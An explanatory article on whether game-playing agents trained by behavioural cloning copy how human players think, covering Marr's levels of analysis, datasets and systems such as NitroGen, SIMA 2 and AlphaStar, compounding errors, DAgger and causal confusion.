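# Learning from human play: can game agents copy how people think?

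## What does it mean for an agent to copy a human player?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that chooses actions in a game, such as moves in chess or key presses in a shooter. Most current agents learn to play, some by trial and error and some from records of people playing. An agent that learns from people can end up choosing much as they do, but it may not reach its choices in the same way.

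A *demonstration* is a recording of what was on the screen or board while a person played and what the person did. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives an agent's probability for each action in each situation. In a chess position, for example, a policy might give 0.6 to capturing a pawn, 0.3 to retreating a knight, and 0.1 to all the other legal moves together. The agent then either picks a move at random according to those probabilities or plays the most probable one.

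### Learning from people and learning from the score

*Behavioural cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) describe the task as learning, from pairs of situations and human actions, the probability that a human player picks a given action in a given situation. Their formulation includes no reward or notion of winning.

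Training adjusts the network to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

L = −∑ₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here oₜ is what the player observed at step t, aₜ is what the player did, π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to that action, and the logarithm is natural. The player's move adds 0.69 to the loss if the policy gave it a probability of 0.5, 2.30 if the probability was 0.1, and 0.01 if it was 0.99. Training adjusts the network's weights over many moves to lower the total loss.

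When players disagree, the policy that minimises the loss chooses each move as often as the players do as a group. Suppose 70% of players capture in some position and 30% retreat. A policy that gives the two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 per move, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 0.76 for an overconfident 0.9 and 0.1. A lower loss does not always mean better play. In Kanervisto and colleagues' experiments, the training loss kept falling long after the agents' scores had stopped improving, and most of the improvement in play came within the first 10 to 50% of training.

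*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to increase a reward, such as the game score. In self-play, the agent's opponent is a copy of itself, so the supply of games is limited only by computing power, and a win earns the same reward however strange the moves that led to it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this work through AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which combined self-play with learned judgements of moves and positions and with search, the systematic examination of possible continuations. Kanervisto and colleagues mention agents that needed thousands of years of in-game time to train. Developers also use behavioural cloning to give an agent a start and then reinforcement learning to improve it.

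Self-play has produced agents stronger than any person at chess and Go, but it does not train them to choose moves the way people do. Rautureau and Piette (2025) argue in *CogniPlay* that strong game programs fail to replicate the intuitive, pattern-based decisions that psychologists observe in people. Behavioural cloning trains agents to imitate human choices, but it is less clear how much of the thinking behind those choices they also learn.

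### Three players and one pawn

Suppose three chess players reach the same position and all capture the same pawn. The first takes undefended pawns out of habit. The second calculates three moves ahead and sees that she will keep the pawn. The third captures it because his coach told him to in positions like this.

The recording holds three identical entries, and each adds the same term, −log π(capture | o), to the loss. The term is the same whether habit, calculation or a coach led to the move. Training on these entries therefore cannot favour a network that calculates over one that associates this arrangement of pieces with a capture. Over thousands of games, the three players' moves would start to differ, and training might then produce internal processes that resemble calculation, if those predicted the moves better. But the loss does not require such processes, and a mathematical proof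 shows that moves alone do not determine the reasons behind them.

An agent could copy several things from these players. It could copy their actions, which here means capturing the pawn. It could copy their goals. All three may want to win, though the coached player may care more about pleasing his coach, and a parent playing a small child may be trying to lose. It could also copy the steps that lead each player from seeing the board to touching the piece. The three players' steps have almost nothing in common. *Process copying* means reproducing those steps as well as the choice they lead to.

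Lastly, an agent could copy the thoughts that a player can put into words, which some researchers now use as training data alongside the moves. These thoughts overlap only partly with the process. The calculating player can recite her three moves but may not know why she thought of the capture before the thirty or so alternatives. The habitual player, if asked for a reason, may give a calculation that she never made. Psychologists call a version of this problem demand characteristics, where people in experiments tend to give the answers they think the experimenter wants.

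### Marr's levels of analysis

The standard way to distinguish a choice from the process behind it comes from *Vision* (1982), by the computational neuroscientist David Marr. He proposed that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

| Level | What it explains | Cash register | Pawn capture |
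|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the device computes, and why | Addition, because it fits the rules of shopping | A move that helps to win the game |
| Representation and algorithm | How the device encodes its input and output, and by what steps it gets from one to the other | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Recognising a pattern, calculating three moves ahead, or recalling advice |
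| Implementation | How matter carries out those steps | Gears or transistors | A brain, or a network running on chips |

The "why" in the top row covers what a task requires of the computation. A shopper, for example, expects the order in which goods reach the cashier to make no difference to the bill, and expects to pay nothing overall after buying and then returning an item. Marr points out that conditions like these define addition, which is why the register adds prices rather than multiplying them. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that explaining why a device needs to compute something means looking outside the device, at its environment and the tasks it faces there. Goals belong to this "why" half of the computational level. Actions are the outputs of the computation, and process copying concerns the middle row. A player's spoken thoughts are incomplete evidence about the middle row,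 not a separate level.

Marr describes the three levels (computation, algorithm and hardware) as only loosely coupled. A child who adds on paper from right to left may follow the same algorithm as a cash register, though the hardware is very different. A machine that adds in binary gets the same totals by different steps. Behavioural cloning trains a network on examples of inputs and outputs, so it constrains what the network computes but leaves open many ways of computing it.

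Psychologists have long taken certain patterns in human behaviour as evidence that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern neural networks undermine much of this evidence, because they show similar behaviour without having such rules built in. The symbolic theory may still be right at the computational level, as a description of the problem people are solving, while people solve it using something closer to a neural network. *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) argues similarly that when language-model agents stand in for people in social simulations, plausible output does not guarantee that the reasoning behind it resembles a person's.

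*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to current AI systems and lists several objections to it. Some theorists would split the middle level in two, separating an algorithm from the mental architecture that runs it. Algorithm and implementation are also hard to separate in neural networks, since a network's steps exist only as arithmetic on its weights. There may therefore be no clear yes or no answer to whether a game agent's network follows a person's algorithm, and resemblance probably comes in degrees.

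### Four tests of process copying

Marr's own work contains a precedent for using behaviour to settle such questions. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for stereo vision, the matching of the two eyes' images to recover depth. Both were based on the same computational theory. Measurements of human perception convinced them that the brain used something close to the second algorithm, not the first. Behaviour can therefore provide evidence against a proposed process, if researchers compare more than the final answers. This suggests four tests for game agents.

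**The agent makes the same kinds of error as the human.** Marr writes that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when they reach their limits or lack critical information. A player who moves by habit will take a pawn left as bait, while one who calculates will go wrong when the refutation comes on the fourth move. An average score can hide such differences. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. A person who was counting would not show this gap. A behavioural clone is trained to predict human moves, including blunders, so only its errors in positions unlike those in the training data give much evidence of how it chooses moves.

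**The agent slows down on the same decisions as the player.** Psychologists use reaction times to infer hidden steps. Ku and colleagues recount a classic result in which people respond faster to "a canary can sing" than to "a canary can fly". The usual explanation is that the second takes an extra step, from canary to bird to flying. A plain clone doesn't take extra steps on harder decisions. The network that Kanervisto and colleagues used, for example, passes every image through the same few layers, so an obvious move takes as much computation as a difficult one. If an agent does search, researchers can compare the number of positions it examines with a person's thinking time. A developer could also train a network to predict how long people pause, but the pause would then be another copied output.

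**The agent makes the same choices as the player in unfamiliar positions.** Suppose the pawn position gains a distant bishop, so that the capture now loses a rook three moves later. The habitual player still captures, but the calculating player declines. An agent that agreed with both players in ordinary positions can agree with only one of them here. The position has to be new to both the agent and the person; otherwise, the agent may have the answer from its training data.

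**It changes its choice as a person would when one step of the reasoning is altered.** If the coached player hears that his coach has changed her mind, he stops capturing, but the same news doesn't change what the other two players do. Researchers can test a network in an equivalent way with an intervention such as activation patching, in which they replace the activity at one point with activity from a different input and see whether the output changes. Ku and colleagues explain that this is necessary because a pattern of activity can correspond to an idea without playing any part in producing the behaviour. This is the most demanding of the four tests because researchers need a hypothesis about the steps before they can alter one, but I expect it is also the most informative.

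Passing only the error test or only the time test would be weak evidence, since very different processes can produce the same results on either. Ku and colleagues describe vision-language models that misassign the features of objects, much as people do under pressure. Shown a red square and a blue circle, the models may report a red circle. Ku and colleagues infer that people and models share a form of internal interference. That is a reasonable guess, but *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* gives grounds to distrust this type of inference from similar behaviour.

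### A field that mostly measures moves

Research on human-like play has seldom used tests of this sort. In the master's thesis *Human-Like Game-Playing Agents Beyond Behavioural Alignment* (UCLouvain, 2026), Rautureau argues that the field has narrowed to matching human behaviour and neglected the cognitive and social sides of play. On this view, imitating a playing style may reveal which decisions people make, but not how or why they make them.

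In the thesis, Rautureau distinguishes *behavioural alignment*, how closely an agent's choices resemble people's, from *cognitive plausibility*, how realistically its methods could be compared to the workings of a brain. For example, a search that visits a dozen positions is more plausible than one that visits millions. Rautureau concedes that such judgements are subjective and a matter of degree, and finds no conclusive evidence that an agent with one property will also have the other.

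The usual measure, move matching, counts how often an agent's choice agrees with the human one. It has flaws even as a measure of behaviour, because it can give a less faithful copy a better score. Suppose people capture 60% of the time in some position and retreat 40% of the time. An agent that chooses with exactly those frequencies agrees with them 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while an agent that always captures agrees 60% of the time. Averaging over a population causes another problem, because the result may resemble a crowd voting on each move more than any actual player. In chess games from 2017 on the website Lichess, Rautureau found that the averaged policy was markedly less focused than the individual players were.

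The social side of play is harder to measure. People cheat, mock their opponents, go easy on them or lose on purpose, and a program that treats a game as a puzzle to solve leaves all of this out. Playing like a human is also different from seeming human to an opponent. *Human-like AI in Strategy Games*, a 2025 master's thesis from Delft, found that opponents with a more human-like style of play were not necessarily more believable to the people who played against them.

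Rautureau's diagnosis is more convincing than the remedies so far. A statistical test meant to compare an agent with individual players instead of an average did not work. Even at its best setting, it classed about 59% of the real players as outliers. The experiments with plausible search went better. In Atari Go on a 9 × 9 board, a program that kept only 120 positions in memory played as well as one that kept 10,000. But it judged positions largely by playing out random continuations, which Rautureau admits is unrealistic for people, and he did not check whether any of these programs chose moves more like a person's. The experiments also leave out the social side.

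## How do agents learn video games from recordings of people?

A program can learn chess from the moves that players write down, but most video games leave no such record. Videos posted online usually show only the screen, not the keys the player pressed or how they moved the mouse. Anyone who wants to clone video game players therefore has to obtain these actions first, then divide a continuous stream of input, with many actions a second, into steps that a network can predict.

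### From a recording to a policy

Recording software saves the screen and the player's inputs with timestamps from the same clock. For *GameHorizon Suite*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 experienced players, who recorded 5,000 hours of play across 21 commercial games at 60 frames a second. The logs contain about 411 million keyboard and mouse events, or nearly 23 a second, of which 20 are samples of mouse movement.

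Researchers then divide this stream into steps. *Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses steps of 200 milliseconds. It counts a key press shorter than 100 milliseconds as a tap, and a longer one as a hold in every step it overlaps. This loses some of the player's timing. Two players who react 40 milliseconds apart may produce the same entry in the data, so an agent trained on it cannot learn the difference.

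Mice also report movement on different scales. Ouyang and colleagues correct for this with moments when the player moves a visible pointer, for example through a menu. There they can compare the units r that the mouse reported with the distance p, in pixels, that the pointer travelled, and fit a single scale factor:

k = ∑ᵢ rᵢpᵢ / ∑ᵢ rᵢ²

Suppose the mouse registered 10 units of movement while the pointer moved 15 pixels, and later 20 units while it moved 31. The conversion factor is then k = (150 + 620) / (100 + 400) = 1.54 pixels per unit. When the game hides the pointer, the same factor converts the mouse movements that turn the camera.

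Researchers have to remove idle play before training. If a player presses nothing in 80% of time steps, a policy that gives "do nothing" a probability of 0.8 at every step already has a fairly low loss, but it will never move if it always plays its most probable action. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this problem when their model, trained on 71,000 hours of raw video, predicted inaction too often. They kept only stretches in which the player was pressing a button or moving a stick in at least half of the time steps, which left 55% of the data, or about 40,000 hours. The filter probably removes some real decisions too, because it can't distinguish a player who is waiting behind a door for an opponent from one who has stepped away from the game.

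The network then predicts actions from pixels. Magne and colleagues' agent, NitroGen, takes a single frame of 256 × 256 pixels. An image encoder converts the frame into 256 lists of numbers, and a second network uses them to produce the next 16 actions together, each consisting of button presses and joystick positions. Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving it earlier frames as well.

The log-probability loss in the previous section suits a choice between separate moves, but a joystick can point anywhere. Suppose half of the players pass a pillar on the left and half on the right. A network that minimises its average squared error will steer into the pillar. NitroGen avoids this with *flow matching*, which trains a network to turn random noise into one of the actions that players took. For each recorded action a, the training program draws a random number ε and mixes the two:

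x = (1 − t)ε + ta

Here t lies between 0 and 1. The network receives the frame, x and t, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. If the player pushed the stick fully right (a = 1), the noise was −0.4 and t was 0.5, then x is 0.3 and the correct prediction is 1.4. Moving at that rate for the remaining half of the way leads from 0.3 to 1. During play, the agent starts from fresh noise and takes 16 small steps in the predicted directions, whether a jump is easy or difficult. Depending on the starting noise, it goes left or right of the pillar.

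Finally, an agent that plays live has to keep up with the game. Magne and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling the game's clock and pausing the game while the network computes. They replayed recorded human inputs with and without the pauses to check that pausing did not disturb the game's physics, and left real-time play to future work. In *SIMA 2*, which plays live, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) used Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini model. Larger versions reason better, but the agent has limited time to act.

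### Three ways to find out which keys a player pressed

The most direct way to get labeled recordings is to pay people to play while software logs their inputs, as Wang and colleagues did. The labels are then the player's actual inputs. The cost has kept these datasets small compared with the amount of play that people post online for free.

Researchers can instead use a small logged dataset to label a large unlogged one. They train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers which keys were pressed from the video frames before and after. Its task differs from a policy's in what it may look at:

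policy: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

inverse dynamics model: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

The inverse dynamics model receives the whole clip, while the policy receives only the frames up to the present. If the inventory opens in the next frame, the inverse dynamics model can use how the game responds to keys to infer that the player has just pressed the inventory key. The policy has to predict the key press beforehand, which requires some idea of what the player wants.

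A test by Wang and colleagues gives a rough measure of the gap. They showed four general vision-language models (networks that take both images and text) frames from human play and asked them to choose among four sequences of actions. The models picked the sequence shown in the frames 44.5% of the time and the sequence that came next 34.6% of the time. Guessing would score 25%. The second figure rose to 41.8% when the models received descriptions of the player's medium-term goal and longer strategy as well as the immediate operation. That suggests that players' goals help explain their actions and are hard to infer from a few frames. However, a vision-language model had written the goal descriptions after seeing the recorded actions, so some of the improvement may come from hints about the answer.

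An inverse dynamics model can only infer inputs that change the picture. If a player nervously taps the reload key with a full magazine, nothing changes on screen, so the model misses the keypress.

The third way uses videos posted by players who run software that draws a controller in a corner of the screen and lights up each button as they press it. This practice began mainly among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, and later spread to other players. Magne and colleagues collected 38,739 such videos from 818 people. Their program finds the controller by comparing 25 frames of each video with about 300 templates, and a neural network then reads the buttons and the position of each stick. They trained this network on 8 million artificial frames, which they made by drawing controllers with random button presses over game footage.

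To check the labels, Magne and colleagues recorded six games with the true inputs logged. The program identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames, and its stick positions had an R² of 0.84 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The button figure probably overstates the program's accuracy, since people leave most buttons alone most of the time and a program that always reported "not pressed" would often be right. Other errors come from the videos. The overlay lags slightly behind the player, and some players reassign their buttons, so the same input means "jump" in one video and "attack" in another. The researchers also hide the drawn controller from the policy during training so that it can't get the inputs from the screen.

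### StarCraft, Counter-Strike and Minecraft, 2019–2022

AlphaStar, the earliest of the well-known systems, plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight in real time. The game saves replays that contain every command. Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind, who described AlphaStar in *Nature* in 2019, first trained it to imitate players in 971,000 replays, all by people in roughly the top fifth of the rankings. The resulting agent ranked above 84% of human players. Reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of the agent then raised it above 99.8%. Throughout that stage, the training penalised AlphaStar for moving too far from the imitation policy, which kept it from losing human strategies it was unlikely to rediscover by chance.

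Researchers had no convenient way to run thousands of games of Counter-Strike, a team shooter, at high speed, so large-scale reinforcement learning was impractical. Pearce and Zhu (2021) used behavioural cloning instead. They joined public servers as spectators, recorded 95 hours of play, and worked out the actions from the data the game exposes about each player. They also used a smaller set of expert demonstrations. The agent played from pixels in real time and matched the game's medium-difficulty computer opponents. Pearce and Zhu describe its style as humanlike.

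OpenAI's Video PreTraining (Baker et al., 2022) made inverse dynamics models the standard method. Contractors recorded about 2,000 hours of Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building, with their inputs logged. An inverse dynamics model trained on this footage then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with inputs, and a policy learned from those labels. This policy could chop trees and craft simple tools. After reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe, which takes skilled people more than 20 minutes, in 2.5% of ten-minute games. The same reinforcement learning from a random start achieved almost nothing, because an agent that presses keys at random hardly ever earns the first reward. As with AlphaStar, the reinforcement learning penalised departures from the imitation policy.

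### NitroGen and the reach of imitation alone

Each of these agents learned one game. Luo and colleagues distinguish strength within a game from transfer to another game, and NitroGen is a test of whether imitation can produce transfer. It trained on 40,000 hours of recordings from more than 1,000 games, without reward or text. Language contributed only indirectly, through an image encoder that other researchers had trained on captioned pictures.

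Magne and colleagues tested the agent on 30 tasks, such as beating a boss or reaching a place, in 10 games, and people judged whether it succeeded. Without further training, it completed a fair share of the tasks across very different kinds of game. Some games have fixed levels the agent may have seen in training, and others generate new levels each time. It did about equally well in both, so memorising levels cannot fully explain its success.

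The transfer experiments are more informative. Magne and colleagues removed one game from the training data, trained NitroGen on the rest, and then trained it further on a limited amount of data from the missing game. They compared it with an identical network trained on the missing game alone. The earlier training improved task completion by 10% on average in a roguelike (a type of game with randomly generated levels) and by 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks built on that game's own mechanics.

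These gains are relative, so if the network trained from scratch completed 40% of its combat tasks, a gain of 52% would bring it to 61%. The pattern across tasks also suggests that the agent had learned actions that look much the same in many games. Imitation carried over well for dodging and walking towards an exit, but not for using one game's special mechanics, which a person might have worked out by reading the menu.

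Later tests by other groups were much less favourable. Ouyang and colleagues gave NitroGen eight attempts at each of 300 Minecraft tasks, and it failed all 2,400. Wang and colleagues tested how well its actions matched those of human players in games it had not trained on. It picked the human sequence of actions in 22% of the multiple-choice questions, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Two other agents trained on human play did little better on the same questions, at 24.4% and 28.1%. One of them, JARVIS-VLA, scored 54.2% on recordings from Minecraft, which it had trained on.

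Neither test is quite fair to NitroGen. It cannot take instructions, so it could not be told which Minecraft task to do. Wang and colleagues had to translate its gamepad actions into keys and match them to the nearest option. They marked an answer wrong if it resembled none of the options, which is how a score can fall below chance. Even so, the results show how much the agent depends on the picture alone making the right action obvious. Magne and colleagues describe it as a fast-reacting model that cannot plan far ahead. It works from a single frame, so once an enemy runs behind a wall, it has no information that the enemy is there, whereas a person would remember.

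### SIMA 2 adds a language model and practice

SIMA 2 starts from Gemini, which has broad knowledge of language and images but can hardly play video games. With prompting alone, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the games and research environments used for training, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. Most of the training data the SIMA Team then added was recorded human play.

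The team collected this play in two main ways. In one, people played freely and described their actions afterwards. The team notes that these descriptions are not causally tied to what the player intended at the time. In the other, one person watched and gave instructions while a second carried them out, so each instruction came before the actions. Gemini Pro, a language model, also added reasoning and dialogue to a small set of the training examples. The added text is a plausible account of the play, but the players may have been thinking something quite different.

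SIMA 2 then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check success. It ended with about double the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and close to that of experienced human players in the games it had trained on. It remained noticeably weaker at combat and gathering resources.

SIMA 2 learned to control the keyboard and mouse mostly from human recordings and later practice, since Gemini could barely act without them. Its understanding of unusual requests came mostly from Gemini. When a user asked for "the house colored like a ripe tomato", the agent went to the red one. It also followed instructions in French and Mandarin, although the gameplay data were in English. In Minecraft, which was not among its training games, it completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories tested, while SIMA 1 completed tasks in two. Gemini's training data presumably included a great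 deal about Minecraft, so this is not the same as a person playing an unknown game for the first time. The added training also lowered the model's score on a competition mathematics test by 15% relative to the original Gemini model.

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without further human recordings. One Gemini model sets a task based on what is on the screen, the agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. The SIMA Team reports that SIMA 2 learned new skills this way in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not previously trained on.

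There is no reason to expect this practice to make the agent more human. The team adjusted the scoring until it matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts, but those people were judging how well the agent had done the task. The score also rewards the agent for avoiding unnecessary actions, whereas people playing a survival game wander off, jump for no reason and stop to look at the view.

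### How much of the skill comes from people?

SIMA 2 mixes its ingredients, which makes it hard to see how much each contributes. Ouyang and colleagues report the stages separately. They began with two versions of Qwen3.5, a general vision-language model, and trained both on recordings from 172 games, which come to only 16.4 hours of play after selection. They then applied reinforcement learning in 16 small games built for the purpose, with rewards calculated from the state of the game. The share of attempts that succeeded on the 300 Minecraft tasks changed as follows:

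| Model | Before game training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (9 billion parameters) | 9.2% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| Larger (35 billion parameters) | 7.8% | 23.4% | 41.0% |

For the smaller model, imitation alone seems to have done almost nothing, since the difference of 1.3 points is within the margin of error. In a second experiment, however, Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 rounds of reinforcement learning on the smaller model with and without the imitation stage. Success in Minecraft rose from 17.7% to 51.7% with imitation, but only from 12.7% to 16.7% without it. The human recordings had evidently taught the model something that its score before reinforcement learning did not show, most likely which combinations of keys and mouse movements are worth trying. Video PreTraining had shown a similar pattern four years earlier.

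Reinforcement learning also changed how the model played. At the start, 65% of its steps in the practice games combined several inputs, such as aiming while firing. After 100 rounds, 93% did, although the training didn't directly reward combinations. In Minecraft, the smaller model improved much more at combat, where its success rate rose from 12.5% to 52.3%, than at gathering materials, where it rose from 6.6% to 10.4%. Five of the 16 practice games were about combat, and none involved anything like mining.

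*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no human recordings. One AI system adapts browser games so that a program can read the state of the game and measure progress. A second system writes a separate program for each game, which then plays without further help. A third, a vision-language model, plays by looking at the screen and adds a short note about each action. Together, the programs and the vision-language model produced 307 hours of play. The programs cost about $11 per game to write and about $0.13 per hour of play to run, compared with about $55 per hour for the vision-language model.

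Jiang and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen3.5 to predict the recorded actions, giving extra weight to actions that came just before progress in the game. On 50 games kept out of training, its average progress rose from 14.3% to 31.2%. The smaller model from Ouyang and colleagues, which had learned from people and then practised, reached 19.0% on the same games, though Jiang and colleagues had to adapt it to their set-up. Fifteen people playing the games for the first time reached 69.4%.

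This is still technically behavioural cloning, but the demonstrators are programs. Developers who only want an agent that plays well can increasingly use other sources of data, which are sometimes cheaper than human recordings. Researchers who want an agent that plays as people do still need those recordings, and further training to raise the agent's score is likely to weaken what it learned from them.

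### Can people tell the difference?

Researchers usually ask people to judge how human an agent looks, because success rates do not measure this. In the *Navigation Turing Test* (2021), Devlin and colleagues showed judges videos of a person and of an agent walking to a goal in the game Bleeding Edge, and asked which was the person. The agents had learned by reinforcement learning, and the judges usually picked out the human. Devlin and colleagues also trained networks to replace the judges. The best of these accurately separated human from agent recordings, but could not reliably reproduce people's finer judgements about which of two agents seemed more human.

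Two years later an agent passed this kind of test. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani and colleagues (2023) collected hundreds of judgements from people recruited online, who could not reliably tell the new agent from a person. Its designers had trained it by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, adjusting the rewards to discourage the kinds of movement that give agents away. An agent can therefore pass without learning from recordings of people or from how they think.

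In *Behavioural Cloning in VizDoom* (2024), Spick and colleagues trained agents on recordings of people playing Doom 2 and compared their camera movements and routes with those of human players. The cloned agents were weaker than agents trained by reinforcement learning but moved much more like people, and separate clones could learn an aggressive or a passive style. Justesen and colleagues (2025) cloned players of a two-against-two tactical shooter, and people who evaluated the agents found their play human-like. These agents sensed the world through a small set of invisible rays that measured the distance to walls and other objects, so they acted on very different information from a human player, who sees the screen.

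A claim that an agent passed as human is more reliable when it is based on more judgements. Suppose people can identify the agent 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing. With 100 independent judgements, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the result will often look like guessing. With 1,000, the margin is about 3 points, which is small enough to reveal the difference. The judges' experience also matters, since a regular player may notice an odd route that a newcomer would miss.

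An agent may fail the test because its behaviour differs from a person's in ways that have little to do with thinking. Even an agent that planned exactly as people do would fail if its camera turned too smoothly. A pass means that the judges found no telling difference in the clips they saw, but short clips of walking or shooting contain few decisions that would distinguish a player who plans from one who reacts. NitroGen's results suggest that an agent can get through many such moments using a single frame.

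The SIMA Team asked people who had never played Minecraft or ASKA to attempt some of the same tasks as the agent. These beginners succeeded on about 19% of their first attempts in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA, and the team thinks the agent is approaching this level in new games. But the people tended to fail because they ran out of time, while the agents failed because they explored badly. The people also improved so quickly that the team stopped regarding them as beginners after two or three tasks.

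## Why can an agent that predicts players well still play badly?

Researchers usually test a cloned agent on recordings held out of training. A person chose every action in those recordings, so even after the agent predicts wrongly, the next frame shows the result of what the person did. When the agent plays, its own actions determine what it sees next, and a mistake can take it somewhere no player went. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it plays.

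### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent has learned to steer a racing kart from recordings of a good driver, who keeps to the middle of the track. The agent turns slightly too late and ends up near the edge. The recordings contain few views from there, so its next prediction is less reliable, and it may drift further out.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on this damage in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as:

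J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a game of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is π and the player's is π*. The error rate ε is how often the agent picks a different action from the player in situations the player reached. T is squared because the agent can go wrong at any of T steps, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps of play.

If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and never recovers from one, the chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Over a game of 100 steps, it spends about 37 steps off course on average. If each error were corrected at once, the average would be 1. The gap widens in longer games. With an error rate of 0.1%, an agent that cannot recover spends about 4.9 steps off course in a game of 100 steps and 18.8 in a game of 200, nearly four times as many.

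The bound describes the worst case, which in the first example is 100 bad steps, the entire game. Ross and colleagues also prove a version in which the number of extra bad steps is at most uTε, where u is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the player takes over straight afterwards. For example, u is small on a wide road and large beside a cliff. But in this version ε is the error rate in the situations that the agent reaches, which cannot be measured from recordings of the player.

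### DAgger and the player on call

Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing data:

1. A person plays, and the researchers train a policy on the recording.
2. The policy plays and gets into situations that the person did not.
3. For each of these situations, the person gives the action she would have taken.
4. The researchers add her answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
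5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, and finally keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In early rounds, the person can also control some of the steps. This keeps a poor policy from filling the data with situations a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the steering for each image. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were all alike and none included a recovery from the edge. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the agent no longer fell off. DAgger also fixed a problem in a version of Super Mario Bros., where the cloned Mario often stood pressed against an obstacle. The expert had always jumped from further back, so the cloning data contained no example of getting unstuck.

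Nobody can collect the expert's answers in advance, because each round needs answers about situations that the latest policy has just produced. A lap of the kart track gives about 1,000 images, so 15 rounds require around 15,000 steering decisions. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and answer any number of questions. A human expert also has to say how she would steer while the policy is steering, and her answers may differ from what she would do if she were in control.

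### When plain cloning avoids the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning is not always fundamentally worse than methods that can query an expert. Many researchers had taken the T² bound to mean that it was for more than a decade. The paper analyses cloning with the log-probability loss described earlier, which most developers already use.

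Their argument looks at whole games instead of single steps. Until the agent first disagrees with the expert, both are in the same situations. The chance that they disagree at some point in a game is therefore the same whichever of them is playing, and a disagreement can cost at most the reward for the whole game. If that chance is 5%, the agent loses at most 5% of the maximum reward, however long the game is. Foster and colleagues then show how quickly the chance falls as the number of recorded games, n, rises. With high probability,

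J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J now stands for total reward, so the left side is how much less reward the agent earns than the expert. R is the largest possible reward for a game, |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If each step is worth up to one point, R equals the number of steps, so this gap grows in proportion to the length of the game rather than its square.

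This is consistent with the 37 steps in the earlier example, which fixed the error rate at 1% per step. At that rate, the chance of going wrong at least once is 63% in 100 steps and 87% in 200. But longer recorded games also contain more examples to learn from, and under Foster and colleagues' conditions this lowers the error rate per step enough to offset the extra steps.

The conditions are strict. The agent must use one set of weights throughout the game, as nearly all current agents do. The network must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and the expert must always act the same way in the same situation. If the expert's actions vary, the number of games needed can again grow with the square of the game's length. Letting the agent ask the expert what to do does not, in general, remove this problem.

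People meet neither of the last two conditions. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the experts were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture, so an exact copy was possible. Longer episodes did not worsen the performance of clones of a simulated walker or of an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, but they did in a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences require a more complex expert. The result helps explain why cloning often works better than the T² bound suggests, but it gives no guarantee for agents that learn from human players.

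### Braking for the brake light

An agent can also play badly because of *causal confusion*, which means predicting actions from something that accompanies them in the data but did not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Both see the road, but one also sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both predict the driver's actions well, but the one that sees the light drives badly because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

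An example with invented numbers shows why training allows this. Suppose a driver brakes once every 200 steps and holds the brake for 20 steps, and the light shows whether the brake was down on the previous step. The rule "brake when the light is on" matches the driver in 198 of every 200 steps, failing only when braking begins and when it ends. But the light is off when the agent starts driving, so an agent that follows the rule never brakes.

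Now suppose that a mechanic rewires the light to come on at random. The driver ignores it and brakes 10% of the time, as before:

p(brake | light on) = 0.95

p(brake | do(light on)) = 0.10

The term "do" means that somebody set the light rather than just saw it on. The first number can be calculated from recordings, but the second requires an experiment or knowledge of what the driver was responding to.

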